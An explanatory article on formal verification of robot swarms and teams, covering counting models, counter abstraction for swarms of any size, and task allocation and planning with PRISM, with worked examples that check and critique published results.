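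Readers can check all this in the 15-page journal article *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012). The interpretation of 0.59 as a share of settings is based on the 2010 paper, and the full equations could show that it is wrong.

If this interpretation is right, the figure depends on which settings the engineer chose to include. Leaving out all values of γf below 0.5 would raise it a lot without any change to the robots. The cut-off itself would be more useful to an operator who knows roughly how much food there is. Estimating the actual risk for one swarm requires a model that includes randomness, even if that means sampling runs instead of checking them all.

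### What the counts leave out

Konur and colleagues recommend counting for systems of many identical, independent parts, and describe robot swarms as such a system. Foraging robots may be identical, but they are hardly independent, since they compete for the same food and get in each other's way.

Liu, Winfield and Sa, from the group whose foraging model Konur and colleagues adapted, also use difference equations for the average number of robots in each state in *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems* (2009), but they add four avoidance states for robots that are steering around something. In their model and in simulations of eight robots, the swarm gained the most energy at an intermediate resting time. With too little rest, too many robots are out at once for the size of the arena. Konur and colleagues left avoidance out, and in their main scenarios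 a robot's chance of finding food does not depend on how many others are looking. Their swarm therefore gains or loses energy roughly in proportion to its size, and a buyer cannot use the model to work out how many robots are enough.

In her later slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon notes that every state except resting could have its own avoidance state. She also lists versions in which the chance of finding food depends on the number of foragers. Such versions would capture the time robots lose by getting in each other's way, but not an actual crash. A counting model also treats twenty robots spread across the arena the same as twenty stuck in one corner, though the two groups would find different amounts of food.

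Averaging over different types of robot can also mislead. Suppose half the swarm has new cameras and finds food with probability 1 in each step, while the other half has dirty cameras and finds it with probability 0.2. The average probability is 0.6, and a robot with that probability would take about 1.7 steps to find food. In the real swarm, half the robots take 1 step and the others take 5, or about 3 on average. Keeping a separate set of counters for each type avoids this error, but the number of equations grows with the number of types. Liu and colleagues do something similar for robots that change their own resting and searching times. They group the robots that started resting at the same moment and keep a separate time limit for each group.

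Liu and colleagues compared their model with ten simulated runs at each of several rates of food growth, and it matched well except at the lowest rate. Those runs used eight robots. Konur and colleagues, who checked swarms of up to 500 robots, did not run a similar test. They report that their results resemble those of the earlier study, but this leaves the behaviour of hundreds of robots in one arena untested. Proofs for every possible swarm size need a different abstraction.

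### Counting by place: a swarm of small aircraft

A model that counts robots can still include their positions. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, tracked the number of aircraft at each point of a grid. Their scenario came from a 2008 simulation study in which, after a disaster, an operator launches small fixed-wing aircraft from a base to find a person at an unknown location and connect that person to the base by radio. The aircraft have no positioning system and spread out by imitating army ants.

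The grid is a triangle of points 100 metres apart, and from each point an aircraft can continue outwards to the left or the right. The first aircraft to reach an empty point stays there as a relay. Aircraft that pass a relay later deposit virtual pheromone on it, which is just a number that the relay stores and broadcasts. The number decays over time, and when it reaches zero a relay at the edge of the network flies home. An exploring aircraft goes left with probability

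p_L = (0.75 + φ_L)² / ((0.75 + φ_L)² + (0.75 + φ_R)²)

where φ_L and φ_R are the pheromone levels at the next points. If the left point has a new relay with a level of 0.7 and the right point is empty, the first aircraft to choose goes left with probability 2.10/(2.10 + 0.56) = 0.79. A correction then makes up for the shape of the grid. With even choices, half of the aircraft would reach the middle point of the second row and a quarter each of the outer points, because two routes lead to the middle. The correction makes an aircraft on the left of the first row turn left again two times in three, so that each of the three points gets a third.

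Gainer and colleagues simplified the swarm considerably so that PRISM could check the model. Each step of the model represents the ten seconds an aircraft needs to fly from one point to the next, and the pheromone scale has five levels. In the simulations, an operator launched an aircraft every 7.5 to 22.5 seconds. A model that allowed one or two steps between launches was too large to check, so they had exactly one aircraft leave per step. An aircraft that returns to the base waits its turn to leave again.

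Gainer and colleagues also assumed that the aircraft never collide. In the original simulations, 2.6% of 7,500 aircraft collided over 500 trials, or about two aircraft in every five trials. They considered this rate low enough to ignore. A shorter paper, *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, adds that the model also ignores aircraft that get lost.

Unlike the foraging model, this model keeps its randomness, so its probabilities apply to a single swarm. With five aircraft, the probability of reaching the person within 30 minutes was 0.984 at the easiest position and 0.042 at the hardest. The average over all 18 positions is about 0.52, so a coordinator who sent five aircraft would have about an even chance of reaching the person in time, but a very poor chance if the person was at a hard-to-reach position 500 metres away.

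Keeping positions in the model made it very large. PRISM could check every possible run only for swarms of five, six and seven aircraft, on a computer with 196 GB of memory. The model was too large for eight or more, so Gainer and colleagues used random sampling for swarms of up to 20. The results were close to the original simulations, with larger gaps for 5, 9, 10 and 16 aircraft, which they attributed to the small number of samples. The comparison did not include real aircraft.

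Gainer and colleagues also computed the expected time until the swarm is certain to find the person, which was several hours for small swarms. They suggest that planners use such figures to decide how many aircraft and how much energy to bring. However, the model has no batteries, and they acknowledge that battery life greatly limits flight time. An expected time of several hours is useful only if someone can keep replacing or recharging the aircraft.

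### Models built from simulation data

All the results so far are about a model, which may differ from the real swarm. As with the inspection robot, PRISM can check only what somebody wrote into the model. Dixon argues that verification should help designers alongside simulations and experiments with real robots, not replace them.

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues built a formal model from simulation data and compared its results with those from two simulators and real robots. They call this a corroborative approach, and the idea is that evidence from several imperfect methods deserves more confidence when the methods agree. The paper appeared at an IEEE conference in May 2025.

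The case is a public cloakroom in which robots fetch items for visitors. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, move around an arena of 3.7 by 3.7 metres. They wander at random until they find one of three carriers, lift it from below and take it to a deposit zone along the right-hand wall. Abeywickrama and colleagues chose two safety requirements:

1. The robots must not block the fire exit. No robot may enter a red zone in front of it, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around the red one.
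2. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the deposit zone. With five robots, one stationary robot is already too many.

Each robot has three working states (searching, picking up and dropping off), each with its own avoidance state. The paper gives sample difference equations for these, in the tradition of the foraging model, but the models that PRISM checked came from simulation logs. The first simulator is simplified. Its robots recognise objects perfectly, and carriers vanish after delivery. It ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds. The second, which ran 10 trials, simulates friction, collisions and sensor noise and uses the same code as the real robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues averaged the logs over all trials, sorted the probability of each state into five levels and wrote the result as a continuous-time Markov chain. They then checked about 55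 properties.

The real robots ran five trials, filmed by an external camera system. All three sources agreed that the swarm violates the fire-exit requirement, but they disagreed about how badly. The table gives average times out of 200 seconds:

| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| A robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
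| More than one robot in the amber zone | – | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | – | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues expected differences, because the robots move at random, small inaccuracies add up during a trial and the simulators implement the controllers differently. They think averaging over many more trials might reduce the differences, but running that many with real robots is too expensive. More trials would not remove the differences in the controllers, though. The red-zone figures also get worse at each step towards reality, from 7% of the time to 23% and then 37%. The figure for the real robots is itself uncertain, because the cameras lost sight of robots under carriers. Position data were available 79% to 90% of the time, and the longest gap lasted almost 23 seconds.

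The formal model may have added little to the verdict on the fire exit. PRISM reported that a robot was in the red zone in 14 states of the first model, with an average of 0.07, and in 46 states of the second, with an average of 0.23. Both averages are the state counts divided by 200, the number of seconds in a trial, and the 46 states match the 46 seconds in the simulation logs. Each model therefore seems to describe a single averaged run of 200 steps, in which PRISM counted seconds that were already in the data. Exhaustive checking adds little when there is only one run to check, and averaging the 1,000 different runs removed the variation that might have shown how badly an evening can go.

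The violation itself was also foreseeable from the floor plan. The red zone is 85 by 185 centimetres, or 11.5% of the arena, and nothing in the robots' program keeps them away from it. If five robots were each placed at a uniformly random position in the arena, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time.

The comparison was more useful for designing the swarm. In the simple simulator, the robots avoided each other more often than they did productive work, so they might keep dodging each other indefinitely. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add random time-outs to prevent this. The first version of that simulator also had no drop-off state, and the designers added one after the verification engineers asked for it.

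Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit to keep the robots away. The repaired swarm would be a harder test of the approach, because it is easier to find a fault that occurs at every level than to establish that it has gone. Robots in the simple simulator spent about a fifth as much time in the red zone as the real robots did, so a swarm could easily pass in that simulator and still block the exit now and then.

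## Swarms of any size

PRISM could check every possible run of the ant-like aircraft only for swarms of five, six or seven. A real swarm may be larger, and its size may change as robots are added or lost. Parameterised verification proves a requirement for every possible number of robots at once. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extended it to robots that act partly at random. The full account, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), adds swarms with several types of robot, complete proofs and two more experiments. Counter abstraction records only which states contain at least one robot, whereas the foraging model of the previous section counts the robots in each state.

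### Templates, the environment and types of action

An agent template is a small MDP that describes one type of robot. A swarm consists of any number of copies of each template plus one environment, which is another small MDP for whatever the robots share, such as the food store in a nest. There are four types of action:

- An asynchronous robot action changes the state of one robot.
- An asynchronous environment action changes only the environment.
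- An agent–environment action involves one robot and the environment together, as when a robot puts food in the nest.
- A global-synchronous action involves the environment and every robot, and it is possible only when all of them are able to take part.

Actions happen one at a time. A policy called the scheduler decides which comes next, and a requirement has to hold for every scheduler.

The 2022 article illustrates this with a swarm of two types of robot. Type A robots start in state 1, where an asynchronous action *a* moves a robot to state 2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in state 1. Type B robots start in state 3 and move to state 4 in the same way, but through an agent–environment action *e*. The environment starts in state 5. Once every robot is in state 2 or state 4, the whole swarm can perform a global action *g*, which moves the environment to state 6 with probability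 0.5. With ten robots of each type, the joint model has 2²⁰ + 1 states, just over a million.

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Checking one robot, then two, then three will eventually find a swarm size that violates the requirement if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. A cleverer method can avoid this in many cases but not all, because the four types of action are enough to make a swarm work as a computer.

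A swarm and its environment can simulate a machine with two counters. Each robot is in one of three states, spare, X or Y, and the numbers of robots in X and Y are the values of the counters. The environment adds 1 to the first counter through an agent–environment action that moves a spare robot to X, and subtracts 1 by moving a robot back. To test whether the first counter is zero, it uses a global action that robots in X cannot perform, so the action is possible exactly when X is empty. A two-counter machine can run any computer program if its counters can grow without limit, and here the only limit is the size of the swarm. Deciding whether the environment reaches the state "finished" in a swarm of some size therefore means deciding whether a program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy (2024) point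 out in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* that the problem is undecidable even for finite-state processes and the simplest requirements.

Lomuscio and Pirovano's procedure therefore has three possible results: true, false and FAIL, which means that it could not decide.

### Building the abstract model

The abstract model keeps the exact state of the environment and of each robot named in the requirement. For all other robots, it keeps only the set of occupied states. Robots of the same type are identical, so a result for "robot 1 of type A" also applies to any other robot of that type.

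If the requirement names one robot of type A, that robot is in state 1 or 2. Together, the other type A robots occupy {1}, {1, 2} or {2}, and the type B robots occupy {3}, {3, 4} or {4}. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, plus one state for after the environment has moved to state 6. These 19 states represent swarms of every size. The 2022 article also gives 19 states, with 105 transitions, but its caption refers to a model with one named robot of each type, which would have 37 states by the same count.

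When an unnamed robot acts, the model does not show whether it was alone in its state. The abstract model therefore has two versions of each action. In the "growing" version, other robots remain behind, so the old state stays occupied. In the "shrinking" version, the robot was the last one there. For action *a* the results are:

| Occupied before | Version | Robot stays in 1 (probability 0.5) | Robot moves to 2 (probability 0.5) |
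|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | growing | {1} | {1, 2} |
| {1} | shrinking | {1} | {2} |
| {1, 2} | growing | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2} | shrinking | {1, 2} | {2} |

The scheduler chooses the version. A global action moves all the robots in a state together, so the new set follows directly from the old one. This works only if the robots' part in global actions involves no chance. A designer who needs a random outcome can add it afterwards as a separate asynchronous action.

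The tool PSV-CA (Probabilistic Swarm Verifier by Counter Abstraction) builds this model from a description in a variant of PRISM's language and passes it to PRISM. One of the example requirements in the 2022 article is

P≤0.9 [ F<4 "robot 1 of type A has reached state 2" ]

With at most three steps available, the scheduler maximizes the named robot's chance of success by giving it all of them, for a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The requirement therefore holds for a swarm of any size.

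### Why a "yes" covers every size

Suppose a real swarm has one named type A robot and three others, all in state 1. If the three others move to state 2 one after another, the set of states they occupy goes from {1} to {1, 2}, stays at {1, 2} and ends at {2}. The abstract model can follow the same course by using the growing version twice and then the shrinking version. Every run of every real swarm has a matching run in the abstract model.

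The probabilities also match, because the probability of an abstract step is the sum of the probabilities of the real steps it stands for. For example, after the first robot has moved, the second either stays in state 1 or moves to state 2, each with probability 0.5. Both outcomes leave {1, 2} occupied, so the abstract step has probability 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The remaining difficulty is that a scheduler for a real swarm can use information that the abstract model lacks, such as the fact that exactly four robots are still in state 1. Lomuscio and Pirovano construct a matching abstract scheduler σ̂ by averaging. After an abstract history ρ̂, it chooses the abstract action â with probability

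σ̂(ρ̂, â) = Σ P(ρ) · σ(ρ, a) / Σ P(ρ)

Both sums run over the real histories ρ that look like ρ̂, and the upper one also runs over the real actions a that look like â, so more likely histories count for more. By induction on the length of the history, the probability of each abstract history equals the total probability of the real histories it stands for. Histories that look alike also agree on the named robots and the environment, and the requirement depends only on these. The abstract model can therefore reach any probability of failure that a real swarm can reach, and if the abstract maximum is at most x, so is the maximum for a swarm of any size.

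The theorem applies to swarms with at least one unnamed robot of every type, so the procedure also checks a few of the smallest swarms directly. With one type of robot, this covers every swarm size. With several types, it seems to miss some swarms. For example, if the requirement names one type B robot, a swarm of seven type A robots and one type B robot has no unnamed type B robot, so the theorem does not apply, and the swarm is too large for the direct checks. An additional abstract model without unnamed type B robots would cover such swarms. This gap does not affect requirements that name no robots.

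### Why a "no" proves nothing

The abstract model also contains runs that no real swarm can produce. Suppose every drone in a rescue swarm makes one flight, on which it finds the missing person with probability 0.1, crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns with nothing. The mission succeeds if all the drones have flown, at least one has found the person and none has crashed. With n drones, the probability of success is 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, which is highest for six drones, at 0.269.

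The abstract model gives 0.45. Its scheduler uses the growing version to send out drones until one finds the person, which happens before the first crash half of the time. It then switches to the shrinking version, which makes the next drone the last, and that drone avoids a crash with probability 0.9. In a real swarm, the number of drones left does not depend on the earlier drones' results. So the requirement "at most 0.3" holds for every swarm size, but the abstract model violates it and PSV-CA would return FAIL.

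Lomuscio and Pirovano also note in the 2019 paper that some abstract runs would need an unlimited supply of robots, such as a run in which robots keep leaving state 1 without ever emptying it. The method therefore cannot verify protocols that work only because the swarm is finite, such as opinion formation, in which robots have to agree on one of several options.

### Robots on a track

The first experiment in the 2022 article uses a classic puzzle about robots on a track. The environment moves all the robots forward in step, and they should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some robots have a position sensor whose reading is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. A robot with a sensor stops when it reads 20 or more, and signals the robots without sensors to stop too.

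Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the worst-case probability that a given robot without a sensor stops outside the target. They built models for specific numbers of sensor robots, up to seven. The largest had 15,676,417 states and took about 190 seconds to build and 770 seconds to check. The probability rose with the number of sensor robots, and it was 1 in the abstract model, which covers all sizes.

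A short calculation shows why. A sensor robot at position 18 reads 20 with probability 0.2, and it then stops everyone one position too early. If each robot takes one reading per position and its signal takes effect at once, the chance that at least one of n robots makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Robots with sensors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false early signal | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

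These figures come from the formula, not the tool. The formula leaves out late stops, which add about 0.04 with one sensor robot and almost nothing with more. A scheduler that can delay signals might do more damage.

An upper bound of 1 guarantees nothing, but here the probability of a false stop does approach 1 as the swarm grows. When any one robot can stop all the others, each additional sensor is another source of false alarms, even though engineers usually add robots to make a system more reliable. If the robots waited for two signals, the chance of a false stop would be 0.42 with seven sensor robots and would still approach 1 in larger swarms. If the robots without sensors waited until more than half of the sensor robots had signalled, the chance of stopping at position 18 would be only 0.03 with seven sensor robots, and it would shrink as more joined. Counter abstraction cannot verify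 this better rule, because knowing which states are occupied does not show whether more than half of the sensor robots have signalled.

### Foraging and jamming

The second experiment again models foraging. Resting robots leave the nest with probability 0.5. A robot of the first type then finds food with probability 0.3 per search, and a robot of the second type, which looks half as far, with probability 0.15. The abstract model has 766,977 states and about 21 million transitions. Building it took around 255 seconds, and checking each question in PRISM then took about 50 milliseconds.

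The question was how likely it is that any robot delivers a unit of food before a deadline. Lomuscio and Pirovano tested eight possible upper bounds for each deadline. The middle row of the table shows the lowest one that held:

| Fewer than … steps | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven for every size: at most | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
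| One robot, by hand | 0.150 | 0.494 | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.931 | 0.966 | 0.983 |

For the bottom row, a single robot of the first type acts at every step. It keeps trying to leave, keeps searching, and delivers the food one step after finding it. All seven values fit the published results. Adding robots does not help because only one robot acts in each step, so a thousand robots get no more done in 15 steps than one does. A deadline in minutes would be different, because a thousand robots could all search at the same time.

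The bounds are also upper limits on the probability of success. An operator would prefer a lower limit, such as "food arrives in time with probability at least 0.9", but the method can't provide a useful one here. In a large enough swarm, the scheduler could spend every step before the deadline on a different resting robot, so no food would arrive in time.

The 2019 paper shows how loose the bounds can be. It proves that no swarm can deliver two units of food in fewer than six steps with probability above 0.5. The true probability is zero, because each delivery takes at least three actions (leaving the nest, finding food and depositing it). The abstract model gives a probability above 0.25 because one robot with food is enough to mark the state "carrying food" as occupied. The growing version of the deposit action then leaves that state occupied, so the scheduler can deposit the same find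 a second time. A hand calculation that counts one find as two deliveries agrees with every entry in the published table.

The third experiment gives much better bounds. Transmitters send messages over four radio channels while jammers try to block them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. For six messages and 25 rounds, the worst-case probability that some message fails to arrive was 0.1935, which equals the chance of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3. Large swarms come close to this bound because, with enough jammers, all four channels are almost certain to be blocked. The bound falls to 0.0026 for six messages in 45 rounds and rises to 0.994 for 14 messages in 25 rounds. The largest model had about 1.08 million states and took just under five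 minutes to build and check.

Lomuscio and Pirovano did not compare any of these results with simulations or real robots. The amount of computation also depends on how many states each robot has, since s states give up to 2ˢ sets of occupied states. The battery-powered drone from the first section, with 22 states, would have up to about 4.2 million. In the 2019 foraging model, robots that searched for at most three steps and found food at most three steps away needed 277,593 abstract states. With both limits raised to four, the tool did not finish within the 150 seconds allowed.

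### Faulty robots

*Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2020), also by Lomuscio and Pirovano, adds faults to the templates. A fault changes one variable in a robot's state by flipping a yes/no value, raising or lowering a number by one, or setting the variable to a fixed value. The engineer specifies the probability that a robot is fault-prone and the probability of each fault for each state and action, with at most one fault per step. At the start, each robot randomly and separately determines whether it is fault-prone, and a global action makes the swarm wait until all robots have done so.

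Every fault-prone robot also has two markers, one for whether it has ever had a fault and one for whether its last action was faulty. Requirements can refer to these markers, for example to specify that whenever robot 1 has a fault, the swarm still reaches its goal later. The tool, PSV-F, adds the faults to the model and passes the result to PSV-CA.

In the test, robots carrying food drop it with probability 0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1 each time they move, and the swarm has to deliver two units. The abstract model had about 2 million states and took 400 seconds to build. The bound on the probability of success was lower when robots dropped food more often, and it was zero when they always did. When the swarm had more time, the bound became high even for robots that often dropped food. Lomuscio and Pirovano conclude that the protocol is somewhat resilient to this fault.

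An upper limit of 0.9 on the success rate is compatible with a real rate of 0.2, so a high limit does not show that a swarm copes well. The abstract model also understates the damage, because when one robot drops its food, the scheduler can use the growing version of the action and keep "carrying food" occupied, as if another robot still had some. A low limit is informative, because no swarm of any size can do better.

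### Exact methods, and newer work

Results are often stronger for swarms modelled without probabilities. One approach is to find a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which nothing new can happen, so that checking swarms up to that size is enough. According to the 2022 article, nobody had found cutoffs for probabilistic swarms, and the track example shows the difficulty. The chance of a false early signal is 0.945 with 13 sensor robots and 0.956 with 14, so a limit of 0.95 holds for the first 13 sizes and fails at the next. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) had already used counter abstraction for swarms without probabilities in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*.

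Eichler and colleagues show that recording only which states are occupied is sometimes exact, so a "no" is as reliable as a "yes". This holds, for example, if robots communicate by broadcasts that any receiver may miss, or if a robot's move depends only on whether some other robot is in a given state. In such systems, adding robots to an occupied state never removes an option. The abstraction is no longer exact if an action pairs exactly two participants, as Lomuscio and Pirovano's agent–environment actions do, because the system's behaviour can then depend on how many robots are in a state.

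Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid abstraction. Their tool, SAFE, works backwards from the unsafe states, using logical formulas that describe swarms of any size. In their example, robots attack a position that a cannon defends. If a blast hits at least one robot at a waypoint but not necessarily all of them, two robots can succeed, provided they move to the waypoint together. From such a result, a designer can learn which swarm sizes are dangerous, but not how likely the dangerous outcome is.

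Some probabilistic problems of unbounded size have complete solutions. *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), by Lomuscio and Pirovano, covers robots that all act at the same moment, and its procedure always gives an answer for requirements with a fixed time limit. In *Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (2024), Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke consider a controller that sends the same command to a whole population of identical robots, each of which responds at random. They show that an algorithm can always decide whether the controller can bring populations of every size into a target state, although the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the robot's description. The algorithm's output is only yes or no, so an operator could not learn from it whether the risk of failure by a deadline is 1% or 30%.

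Work on systems of unbounded size has continued, but the closest recent papers do not compute such risks either. *Reach together* (2025) is about finding a single strategy that brings a group to its goal whatever the number of players, and *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) is about checking whether some number of processes can produce an error. *1-2-3-Go!* (2024) does work with MDPs of growing size, learning a policy as a decision tree and generalising it to larger models. This helps find good policies but does not give a proof for every size. Imperial College London lists the project behind PSV-CA as completed in 2020, and the source code can still be downloaded.

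## Robot teams that share tasks and corridors

Counter abstraction treats the robots in a swarm as interchangeable. A warehouse or hospital may have only three or four robots, each with its own position, battery level and errands, and the operator has to decide which robot does what. For such teams, researchers use model checkers to compute a plan and the probability that it succeeds.

### From a task to a plan

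Suppose a robot has to inspect rooms A, B and C and stay out of the stairwell. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements on a single run, and this one reads

F A ∧ F B ∧ F C ∧ G ¬stairwell

where F again means "eventually" and G means "always". The formula contains no probability. The checker computes the highest probability, over all policies, that a run satisfies it.

The robot's position does not show how much of the task is done, because a robot in room B may or may not have been to room A. The tool therefore turns each part of the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. The automaton for F A has two states, "not yet" and "done". The tool combines the automata with the robot's MDP into a larger MDP, called the product, whose states record the robot's situation and which rooms are finished. With three rooms there are 2³ = 8 sets of finished rooms, so a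 robot MDP with 1,000 states gives a product with 8,000. Runs that enter the stairwell can never satisfy the formula, so the tool can stop following them.

Suppose the robot starts next to room C and visits C, B and A in that order. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.95, and otherwise the robot breaks down. For the last leg it could also take a shortcut past the stairwell. The shortcut gets it to room A with probability 0.97, but it strays into the stairwell on 4% of those trips, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.931. The solver therefore picks the normal route, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. It outputs this probability and the policy, which gives the next move for every position and every set of finished rooms. If the operator forgets the stairwell clause, the solver picks the shortcut and outputs a higher probability, 0.875.

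Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Parker (2019), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, gives ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ F zone4) as the formula for "patrol zones 1 then 4, without passing through zone 3". This formula forbids zone 3 only until the robot reaches zone 1, so a robot that then drives through zone 3 to zone 4 satisfies it. The formula ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ (¬zone3 U zone4)) matches the description. Parker also reports hundreds of hours of autonomous operation with navigation software that was built on PRISM and learned from logs how long people in the building delay the robot.

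### One model for the team, or one robot after another

The exact model of three robots with 1,000 states each is a joint MDP with 1,000³ = 10⁹ states. Recording which of the three rooms are finished increases this to 8 × 10⁹. If each robot has four possible moves, each joint state has 64 combinations of moves. The robots also move in lockstep in the joint MDP, so at every step they all wait for the slowest.

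An early attempt to avoid the joint model concerned mine clearance. In *Probabilistic Verification of Coordinated Multi-Robot Missions*, Chaki and Giampapa (2013) aimed to help designers choose the number and type of robots, the size of the teams and how they coordinate. They modelled the mission as a restricted kind of discrete-time Markov chain and proved theorems that let a designer check each part of the system separately in PRISM and then combine the results. In *Optimizing Robotic Team Performance with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Chaki, Giampapa and colleagues (2014) built team models from observations of robots. They estimated the resulting error in the models by sampling from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and tested the approach on mine detection by a team of Kilobots, small and cheap research robots.

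*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) lets the solver divide the tasks among the robots, which is impossible in a Markov chain because it contains no decisions. The model places the robots one after another, beginning with robot 1. At the start, and whenever robot 1 has finished a task, the solver can choose a "switch" action that moves on to robot 2 at its starting point and keeps the record of finished tasks. Robot 2 passes to robot 3 in the same way. The robots' state counts are therefore added instead of multiplied, which gives 3,000 states before task progress is included and 24,000 with it.

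The order exists only in the planning, and the robots carry out their parts at the same time. This is valid if a single robot can do each task, no task depends on another, and the robots do not affect each other. The probability that the team finishes is then the product of the probabilities that each robot finishes its share, and the solver looks for the division of tasks with the highest product. (All the robots here work towards the same goal, unlike the players in a stochastic game.)

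The method also requires limits on the random outcomes of actions. If robot 1 could end up in either of two rooms at random, robot 2's best plan might depend on which room it was, but robot 2 sets off before anyone knows. Faruq and colleagues therefore use models in which every action either leads to one particular next state or makes the robot fail permanently.

Adding an older robot to the inspection example shows how the division works. The older robot starts at the other end of the corridor, next to room A, and completes each leg with probability 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the newer robot already in the example.

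| Old robot inspects | New robot inspects | Probability that all rooms are finished |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | nothing | 0.729 |
| A, B | C | 0.770 |
| A | B, C | 0.812 |
| nothing | A, B, C | 0.857 |

The plan most likely to succeed leaves the old robot idle, although sharing the rooms would be faster. Faruq and colleagues suggest adding a cost such as travel time, but the old robot would still be idle because the solver would use that cost only to choose between plans with the same probability of success.

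### When a robot breaks down

In the basic method, the other robots don't take over a failed robot's tasks. Faruq and colleagues add reassignment in a second stage. They build a joint model of the robots following their existing plan. Each robot has one action per state, so the model includes only the situations that this plan can produce. They pick the most likely situation in which a robot has failed, solve a new sequential problem from the other robots' positions at that moment, and repeat for the next most likely such situation.

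In the example, the new robot breaks down on its first leg with probability 0.05. If it does, the old robot can inspect all three rooms with probability 0.729, and this backup plan raises the team's chance of success from 0.857 to 0.894. Backup plans for breakdowns on the second and third legs raise it to 0.932 and then 0.973. An operator who is short of time can stop planning after any of these steps and keep the plans found so far.

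Once the robots can replace each other, sending the old robot to A and the new one to C and B also succeeds with probability 0.973, and it takes two legs instead of three if nothing breaks. The method misses this plan because it makes the first division of tasks before it considers breakdowns. Faruq and colleagues acknowledge that their final plan may not be the best.

In their tests, though, it always had the same probability of success as the exact solution. They implemented both methods in PRISM and compared them for two robots on a map with 30 locations, of which at most five could make a robot fail:

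| Tasks | States, sequential | States, joint | Time, sequential | Time, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 480 | 7,200 | 0.09 s | 1.2 s |
| 5 | 1,920 | 28,800 | 0.12 s | 12 s |
| 7 | 7,680 | 115,200 | 0.51 s | 196 s |
| 9 | 30,720 | 460,800 | 4.4 s | 3,218 s |

With nine tasks there are 2⁹ = 512 sets of finished tasks, so the sequential model has 2 × 30 × 512 states and the joint model has 30² × 512. The sequential model is 15 times smaller for any number of tasks, but with nine tasks the method is about 730 times faster. The gap in size would be far wider for larger teams. Eight robots on this map have 30⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹¹, joint positions before counting task progress.

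Each new task doubles the size of both models. Faruq and colleagues also tried the sequential method on teams of four and eight robots, and the computing time rose exponentially with the number of tasks. Adding places where robots could fail also increased the number of backup plans to compute. Faruq later wrote a doctoral thesis on allocation, planning and reallocation, with three algorithms for teams whose robots may fail.

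The backup plans depend on perfect communication, because the other robots must learn at once that one has failed and which tasks are finished. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2025) drops this assumption with an algorithm that suits robots with very limited communication. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and uses a market-like mechanism to divide tasks when it is uncertain what each robot can do. New tasks may also appear while the robots are working. *Right Place, Right Time*, by Street, Lacerda and colleagues, uses continuous-time Markov chains to predict when and where this will happen, so that a robot can already be nearby.

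### Robots in each other's way

The sequential model has no state in which two robots meet. A robot that breaks down in a narrow corridor may block the one that comes to replace it, but in the example above the replacement drives straight through. In their review, Street and colleagues describe a compromise in which each robot has its own MDP and a small joint model covers only the places where robots meet, such as a doorway. If 20 of each robot's 1,000 states lie near the doorway, the joint part for three robots has 20³ = 8,000 states. This works as long as the robots meet in only a few fixed places. Otherwise the joint part grows back into the full model. (For drones, some engineers check the robots two at a time.)

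Often the robots get past each other but lose time. Street, Lacerda and colleagues (2020) measured this delay in *Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty with Congestion-Aware Models*. In a simulated warehouse, they repeatedly sent robots through the same aisles and recorded how long each crossing took with zero to four other robots present. Crossing times got longer and less predictable with more robots. Similar numbers of robots can be grouped into one "congestion band", which reduces the size of the planning problem and the amount of data it needs.

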